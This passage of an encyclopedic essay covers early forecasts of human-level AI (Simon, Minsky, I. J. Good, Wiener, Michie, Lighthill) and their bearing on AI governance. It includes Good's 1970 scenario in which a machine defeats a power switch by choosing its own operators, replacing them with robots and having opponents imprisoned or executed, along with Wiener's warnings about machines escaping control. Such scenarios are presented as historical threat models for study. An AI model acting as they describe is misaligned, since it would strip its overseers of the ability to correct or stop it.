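# Early forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and their influence on AI governance

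## What the forecasts predict and how they can be judged

A forecast of human-level machine intelligence is a prediction of when machines will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. Computer scientists began publishing such predictions in the 1950s, and philosophers, futurists and professional forecasters have since joined them. Some forecasters survey researchers, some extrapolate the price of computing power, and others rely on their own judgment. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, whether it gives one date or probabilities for several years.

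Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive matter outside computer science because people may act on them. AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, funding decisions and company rules that shape the development and use of AI, deals partly with systems that do not exist yet, so anyone who works on it needs some view of how long there is to prepare. A government that expects human-level machines in ten years has reason to act differently from one that expects them in a hundred. Whether such forecasts have changed how governments, funders and founders behave is hard to determine without first knowing what each forecast predicted.

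### The targets

Human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (the H sometimes stands for "high"), means machines that can do what humans can do intellectually. Surveys need a more exact definition, and they use different ones. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that defined HLMI much more strictly, as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions in that survey concern what is feasible, whether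 or not anybody adopts it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with human-level ability across many kinds of task. There is no agreed test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reviews eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. It then defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

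Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects rather than by specific abilities. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine" and thought it would follow quickly once machines could design better machines, a process now known as an intelligence explosion.

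The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that humans are paid to do, and used none of the terms above. The median answer was an even chance within 25 years for 90% of tasks, or by about 2043. For 99% of tasks, the same respondents gave a median of 50 years, or about 2068. Grace and colleagues found a wider gap, with an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. But their two definitions describe nearly the same event, and they suspect a framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same question is worded differently.

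A careful forecaster can specify what counts as HLMI. In a 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed that a machine qualifies if it can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. These thresholds can be changed to suit the forecaster's concern. Someone concerned about unemployment might ask for 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of the machines might choose only computer security, negotiation and AI research, require the skill of the top 10% of workers, and ignore cost. Muehlhauser also noted that if a definition covers nearly all jobs, a machine that reaches human level at the last one will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A forecast of HLMI in this sense may therefore give a date later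 than when the problems begin.

Forecasters who agree about the technology can also give different dates because they are predicting different stages of its development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

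### Dates and distributions

Some forecasters name a year for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, while others give a probability for each of several years, forming a rough probability distribution. The median of that distribution is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, while a group's median forecast is the middle of its members' answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2020 gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. One minister wants to start work now because of the 10% chance by 2030. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, and HLMI would be momentous. Another minister looks at the median and decides to wait, because 2050 is six or seven elections away. Both have read the forecast correctly. But a newspaper that prints only "human-level AI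 by 2050" leaves out the 10% chance by 2030 that the first minister relied on, and the 10% chance that HLMI doesn't arrive this century.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that planners need distributions spanning several decades, rather than single dates or debates between "short" and "long" timelines. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. One reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepted the wide distribution but still thought that most people should concentrate on early arrival, which shows that people who agree on a forecast can disagree about how to plan for it.

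A group's forecast also depends on how its members' answers are combined, and equally correct summaries can give very different results. In the 2018 conference survey, the median estimate for an even chance of automating 90% of tasks was 25 years, while the mean was 65 years because a minority named very distant dates.

### From a date to a policy

People who cite a timeline as a reason to act usually have an argument like the following in mind, but they seldom state it in full.

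1. There is a real chance that human-level machines will arrive within N years.
2. If they arrive before anyone has prepared, the cost will be high.
3. Preparation takes M years.
4. Useful work can start now.

If M is close to N, or larger, it seems to follow that the work should start now.

The invented forecast can illustrate this if we assume that preparation takes ten years and that the probability is spread evenly over the years between the stated dates. A government that starts in 2020 is ready in 2030 and runs a 10% risk that the machines come first. A government that starts in 2030 is ready in 2040 and runs a 30% risk, which is the 10% before 2030 plus half of the 40% between 2030 and 2050. If an unprepared arrival would do $100 billion of damage, those 20 extra percentage points add $20 billion to the expected damage, so the early start is worthwhile as long as it costs less than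 that. A government that plans only around the median date of 2050 would start in 2040, and the forecast implies a 30% chance that the machines will have arrived by then.

If another forecaster puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1% and the other premises stay the same, waiting from 2020 to 2030 can add at most one percentage point of risk, or $1 billion of expected damage. If the early start costs $2 billion, the government should wait, and it may learn something useful about the machines in the meantime. The argument can therefore support either early action or delay, and it supports delay when HLMI is forecast to arrive late.

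The other premises can also be disputed. Sarma and colleagues report a common argument for planning around early dates: if AI comes late, those who prepared early have merely built expertise and ways of testing AI systems somewhat sooner than they needed them. They counter that premature rules can favour large firms over small ones and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure. They add that if the harm in the second premise is terrible enough, it can justify almost any precaution. The example supports this last point. Raising the damage from $100 billion to $100 trillion would justify an early start by a wide margin even under the 1% forecast, so the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the stakes and very little on the date.

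Some measures are worth taking on any plausible timeline, and Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government among them. Others make sense only if AI comes early, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, or only if it comes late, such as a wait-and-see approach to employment. A forecast can make a difference mainly to decisions about these time-dependent measures.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

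HLMI can arrive for the first time only once, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. A forecast can still be partly judged before then, most simply by waiting for one of its dates to pass. A flat prediction of HLMI by the end of 1990 had failed by 1 January 1991. Probabilities need a scoring rule, and a common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If 2030 ends without HLMI, a forecast that gave it a 10% chance by then scores 0.1² = 0.01, and one that gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81. That single result is weak evidence about the quality of the 10% forecast, since a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Similarly, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so its absence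 at the end of that year would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

Intermediate milestones provide more data for judging forecasts. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers dated 32 narrower achievements alongside HLMI, and many of those dates fall long before the one for HLMI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked four near-term questions for the same purpose, including whether highly autonomous cars would be available by the end of 2019. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Nearly all had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the worst. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had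 argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favors his position, although he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. The method's main weakness is that a person may be good at predicting next year's test scores but poor at predicting when machines will match people at everything.

Forecasters can also be judged by how they revise their forecasts. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were inaccurate or that the forecaster learns slowly. The surveys do not show a steady run in one direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a small panel of researchers who answered again in 2019 moved their HLMI date from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically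 significant. The larger surveys that Grace and colleagues compare gave 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

Individual forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. A year later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, moved their dates earlier. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Their reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Critics can check such a revision because it has a defined target and a stated cause.

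Forecast dates can move later through arithmetic alone, without any new pessimism. If 2030 passes without HLMI, the hypothetical forecaster must rescale the remaining 90% of probability to 100%, which moves the median from 2050 to about 2056.

A forecast must be clear to be judged, and many are not. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to learn from old predictions made ten or more years ahead. A 1980 prediction that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to judge, but a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, so we can't tell whether their success rates were good or bad. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a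 bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Often there was also no simple rival method for comparison, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

Another problem with AI forecasts is that they can alter what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip makers adopted it as a target and worked to meet it. An optimistic AI timeline can likewise help fulfil itself by attracting money and talent. An alarming one might lead to restrictions that delay the technology, making the forecast look wrong because people acted on it.

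### Evidence that a forecast had influence

Accuracy and influence are separate matters; a forecast can be badly wrong and still found an institute. Evidence of influence comes in three grades.

The best evidence that a forecast influenced a decision is a document from the time in which the decision-makers cite the forecast's date or probabilities as a reason for their choice. This shows at least that they knew the forecast and thought it worth mentioning. It does not quite show that they would have decided otherwise without it, since officials also look for figures to support what they already want to do. A document that mentions only human-level AI in general is evidence that the idea was influential, but the idea may have had that influence without any forecast date.

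The next kind of evidence is testimony, in which a decision-maker says that the forecast mattered. Testimony can reveal motives that official papers leave out. But people usually give it after the outcome is known, and a founder has some incentive to claim to have foreseen it.

The weakest grade is sequence, in which a decision merely follows a forecast. For example, a survey appears in the spring and a research centre opens in the autumn. The survey may have prompted the centre, or a striking technical result may have prompted both. Announcements in AI are so frequent that almost any decision will closely follow one. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed a series of remarkable thresholds, but that none on its own has produced a dramatic change of policy.

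Evidence of any grade that a forecast influenced a decision is stronger if the decision changed when the forecast date changed. Such comparisons are rarely possible with historical decisions, but they can be made in exercises. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

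## The first generation's dates and I. J. Good's call for safeguards, 1957–1970

The people who founded the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s were the first to predict when it would succeed. Most of them gave their dates in talks and essays about research and did not ask anyone to prepare. In 1970, however, I. J. Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers of a machine he expected around 1994, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

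### Simon's ten years and twenty years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who had turned to programming computers to reason, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's four predictions for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon added that machines able to think,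 learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

The talk drew heavy criticism from psychologists and from mathematicians such as Richard Bellman, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Ten years later no computer was a contender for the chess title and none had found an important new theorem. Computers did not overtake the best human players until the end of the century, according to The Information Philosopher's *Herbert Simon*, so the chess prediction came true about thirty years late. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because Simon did not say which critics had to accept the music, and a determined reader could recast almost any psychological theory as a qualitative statement about a program. The forecast for the "visible future" has no date, so the passage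 of time cannot disprove it.

Simon's best-known forecast comes from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." In a second study for Open Philanthropy, on the history of AI forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser checked the source and found the sentence in a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose, for example, that a machine can process 100 invoices or clear three loads of rubble in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or clear two loads. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up about 33 invoices for each load it clears, while the person gives up only five, so if machines are scarce the person should clear the rubble. Simon expected people to keep jobs of roughly this kind in 1980, along with some unprogrammed problem solving and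 face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That seems only partly right. Comparative advantage determines who does the work, and people can keep one even when machines outperform them at everything. The context therefore weakens Simon's economic prediction considerably but barely affects his technical one. His sentence fits the looser definition of HLMI that Müller and Bostrom used, but not the one in the 2023 survey, which also required machines to be cheaper than people. On either reading, the forecast's deadline passed in 1980, when machines could not do most of the work that people did.

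### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 then and died in 2016. Because he said only that this might happen, the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. In 1967 he made a firmer one, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is thirty years, that period ended in 1997.

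A much bolder forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported him saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and said they would need 15 years.

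Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser collects several reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article misspells the name of its subject, the Stanford robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also says Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. One might add that three to eight years would have drastically shortened the generation that Minsky had allowed in 1967.

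The denial isn't conclusive. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that in 1970 he shared his colleague John McCarthy's opinion that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977. Both dates fall after the field's early confidence had faded. Still, a disputed quotation from an article with so many errors is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, so the 1978 deadline should not count as one of his failed predictions.

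### How widely others shared the optimism

Most early publications on AI gave no view on when the field would reach human level. Researchers who expected quick success had more reason to write about dates than those who didn't, so the famous forecasts probably make the first generation look more confident than it was. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times as fast as a 704. He also offered bets that the machine could read print, and eventually handwriting, faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets but asked how long everyone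 would have to wait.

A funder in the 1960s could therefore have easily found respected sceptics. From 1965, a funder could also have read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's long critique for RAND, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct about the methods of the time.

Some people did plan around dates. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He used the interval to argue for close partnership between people and computers. The partnership might take five years to develop, which left fifteen years to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The late date clearly supported his research programme, because the partnership would hardly have been worth building if machines were about to manage alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec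 later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. This is weaker evidence, because Moravec was describing another man's motives 25 years afterwards, and he described a goal, which is not quite the same as a forecast.

### Good's moving date

Good had worked with Turing during the war and knew the early computers well. He was unusual among the forecasters in expecting machines far beyond human level. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which began as a lecture at IBM in December 1958, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This guess assumed that someone would build the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. If "odds on" meant 60% and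 20 years was his median estimate, the chance of a useful artificial brain by 1979 was 30%.

In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good predicted that machine-led science would grow explosively in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

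| Published | What Good expected | When | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979, within a range of 1972 to 1989, if within a century at all | End of 1989 |
| 1962 | Explosive progress in science, led by machines | 1978 | End of 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century | End of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus ten years | End of 2004 |

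All four forecasts failed, though some were worse than others. The 1965 forecast did about as badly as giving a 60% chance to an event that doesn't happen. That gets a Brier score of 0.36, a little worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Good's guess of 1978 was a single year with no probability attached, although he introduced it with "for what it is worth".

Good's expected date also moved later, from 1978 in his 1962 estimate to 1994 in his 1970 estimate, so the machine went from 16 years away to 24. His 1965 statement that it would more likely than not arrive by 2000 may not have been a revision, since someone whose best guess is 1978 should also think that. But he also wrote in the 1965 paper that the feats of people and computers working closely together by about 1980 would probably encourage large grants for further development. That fits a date near the end of the century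 better than it fits 1978.

### From lizard to Newton

The 1962 essay gives the fullest argument behind the dates. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million were in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lay in the prehuman stage, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He noted that a lizard can't play draughts, but that it is handicapped by a small brain. Once engineers had the lizard machine, he thought, they could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense. A baby Newton or better would cost a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

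Good estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He based this on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred of the branching fibres that receive signals. He suspected the estimate was too high, because electronic parts would one day run a million times as fast as neurons.

In his next paper, Good answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody would pay for a machine with the intelligence of a man when people could make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a bad investment. But he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could also build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money, and that machine would be worth having. By definition it would surpass people at every intellectual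 activity, including designing machines. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

The argument describes what would happen after somebody built the lizard machine, but not when. Good based his dates on his sense of how soon that might be, and this estimate was wrong. By 1978 nobody knew how to build a machine with the general abilities of a lizard, let alone how to scale one up. The hardware was also late. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors did so around 2000. Faster parts alone would not have been enough. Shannon had recognized the difficulty in 1963, when he wrote that even with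 ten billion circuit elements available, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

Good's answer to this was that nobody would need to know. He proposed to start with a large network of partly random connections and let it learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. In 1959 he had suggested that random wiring might solve some design problems by evading them. His guess about which kind of machine would eventually succeed has held up far better than his dates. But carrying out his plan in the 1970s would have required much larger networks and better ways of training them than anyone had.

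The expired dates do not refute the intelligence explosion, because no machine reached the point at which it was supposed to begin. The argument's weak point is that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design a better one, but not that the improvements would stay the same size. If every generation of machines is 50% more capable than the last, the tenth redesign is about 58 times as capable as the original. If the first redesign adds 50% of the original's capability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches double the original. Good allowed for something like this in 1962, when he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation. He thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed, but gave little argument for that.

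### An association to deal with the dangers

Good had been suggesting precautions for over a decade before he proposed an association. In his 1958 lecture he said that machines in charge of science and technology might bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected very little time to pass between having no good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In 1962 he wanted there to be only one great machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge.

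In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the first issue of a journal of environmental studies, Good proposed an association to consider the machine's implications and possible safeguards. He argued that even if the chance of the machine was small, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility." He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed both the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and this was his main reason for raising the matter. Muehlhauser, writing on LessWrong as lukeprog, reproduces the main passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012).

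Good's range for the ultraintelligent machine began in 1984, so 1980 was a sensible deadline for finishing the discussion, four years before the earliest likely arrival and fourteen years before the central date. The case for starting in 1970, however, rests on the stakes and would hold even if the forecast were much later. Good had reasoned in the same way about money in 1965. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", while warning that the value might be negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. Such reasoning can support either building the machine or guarding against it, and it does not depend on an accurate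 forecast.

Good did not say how long the preparation would take, or what an association could usefully do before anyone knew how the machine would work. He did give it one problem to start on, explaining why keeping a hand on the power switch, as some people had suggested, might fail. The machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians. His argument depends on what a clever machine could persuade people to do, so it holds equally well whether the machine arrives in 1994 or 2094.

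There is no sign that anyone founded Good's proposed association in the 1970s, and the discussion he wanted by 1980 did not take place on any scale. His paper apparently attracted more notice for what he let slip in it about his secret wartime work with Turing. The timing was also bad, since by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had concluded that human-level machines were much harder to build than they had supposed, and some public funding had ended. The Singularity Institute, which took up much the same concern, did not open until 2000. By 1982 Good himself was considering building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems behind an ethical machine. He wrote that these problems were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years, so this approach could not be ruled out.

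Good's idea of an intelligence explosion fared much better than his proposal. Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and according to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We*, discussions of the subject rarely omit the passage. Good's forecast therefore belongs to the history of AI governance mainly because of his argument about the explosion, which did not depend on the forecast.

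### Wiener's warning without a date

Ten years before Good's proposal, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning in the journal *Science* that did not depend on a forecast of human-level machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he began from programs that already existed. After 10 to 20 hours of play, IBM's draughts program, which adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener inferred that machines can escape their makers' effective control through speed alone, even if they are no more intelligent than their makers. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand its mistake only when it is too late to switch it off.

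The danger is worse if the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war might win on points but sacrifice the nation if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He asked that human understanding of machines keep pace with their performance.

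Wiener came close to giving a date only once, and only for chess. He reported that friends working on the problem expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, but he was no chess expert and declined to make his own prediction. His friends' forecast held up well, as the computer Belle earned the American master title in 1983. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, but he did not say how long.

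Wiener's warning gave no date, so it could not become outdated as Good's dates did, and a reader who thought human-level machines impossible could still accept it. But a funder persuaded by the article in 1960 could not have learned from it whether the work had to be finished by 1980 or by 2080.

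## The 1972 survey of computer scientists and the Lighthill report

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s came from people who had chosen to publish them. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, asked a larger group of computer scientists when they expected human-level machine intelligence. Most expected a much longer wait than Simon or Minsky had. In the same year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, in which he used the field's failed predictions as part of a case against its central work.

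### Michie's survey

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show the intelligence of a human adult. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The median estimate was therefore between 2014, if the middle group's answers were spread evenly over their range, and 2022, if that whole group meant 50 years.

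Michie did not explain how he had chosen the 67 computer scientists. In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts was unsure whether he had run the poll, but Powell's *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023) traces it to a questionnaire by Michie in the Rockefeller Foundation's archive.

The survey did not ask for probabilities, so the 27% is a share of respondents, not the chance of success within 20 years. Someone who answered "more than 50 years" might have seen a 20% chance of success within 20 years, or no chance at all. If the optimists put that chance at 60% and everyone else put it at 5%, the group's average was about 20%. If everyone else put it at 30%, the average was about 38%.

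Even so, the results fit poorly with the common belief that everyone in the field expected success soon. Only about a quarter of the respondents gave a date within 20 years, although *Life* had reported two years earlier that researchers commonly asked for 15. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions had still not failed by then. The middle group's deadline passed at the end of 2022, when few people would have said that any machine had the intelligence of an adult, so more than half of the predictions have now failed. The remaining respondents answered "more than 50 years", which is hard to get wrong because it covers both 2030 and never. The survey also can't show what the field believed in 1960. By 1972 the respondents had seen Simon's ten-year deadline pass, and some of them may have been more hopeful before that.

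Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had given the same questionnaire to a smaller group in June 1972, when ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. The meeting was perhaps the nearest thing in the 1970s to the association Good had proposed. Michie and Good had been close friends as wartime codebreakers, and Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as one of the texts for the meeting.

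According to Powell, the group listed risks that included people losing control of systems too complex to understand, computers that would help "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Their suggested remedies included state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But they ended by signing a statement that called for no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

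In effect, they accepted that the machines might be dangerous but denied that useful work could start yet. John McCarthy (1972) had told Michie in a letter that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because fundamental discoveries were still missing. In the speech he planned for the meeting, he added that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. This is a reason to wait only if machines that can give such advice arrive before dangerous ones.

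Powell considers the group's claim that it was too early disingenuous, because its members speculated freely and some feared for their funding. In 1971 Michie planned a meeting about threats alone. By the time it took place, he knew that Lighthill's report was likely to hurt his laboratory, and the group's list gave about as much room to benefits as to risks. But the order of these events doesn't establish that worries about funding caused the change, and McCarthy had a respectable reason for not giving a date.

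### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and had never worked in AI. Brian Flowers, the Council's chairman, wanted an outsider's opinion because the Council was receiving more and more AI grant applications. Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer, the PDP-10, and the Council worried about the cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill spent two months on the subject and submitted his survey in 1972. The Council published it with four replies in what became the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

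Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in specific tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling vision or memory. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots, though he also included chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks. Lighthill thought that A and C deserved support and that B was failing. He argued that without B, AI was not a single field, because A belonged with engineering and C with biology and psychology.

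Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program must search. If a problem offers 30 choices at every step, there are about 590 trillion ways to take ten steps, and a computer a thousand times as fast can search only two steps further in the same time. Lighthill found that programs avoided the explosion only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, which was discouraging for anyone who wanted a general-purpose machine.

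In a section titled "Past disappointments", Lighthill wrote that researchers had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". Respected scientists were still writing to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing theirs.

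Lighthill also made his own forecast for the next 25 years. He expected categories A and C to progress and move closer to their practical and scientific applications. He expected B to lose its prestige and then its funding, and AI eventually to split up as a field. He refused to base any research decision on speculation about what might happen after 2000.

Lighthill disagreed with the computer scientists in Michie's survey about dates less than one might expect. Roughly two thirds of them, or slightly more, also thought that human-level machines would come after 2000. They could accept his timeline and still want to fund the basic research immediately, on the grounds that a 50-year project has to start at some point. His cut-off excluded that argument, because he considered only benefits expected within 28 years.

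Lighthill's forecast was partly right. No general-purpose intelligence appeared before 2000, but the field did not break apart, and in 1979 American AI researchers founded a national association. Lighthill nevertheless told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

### The replies and the televised debate

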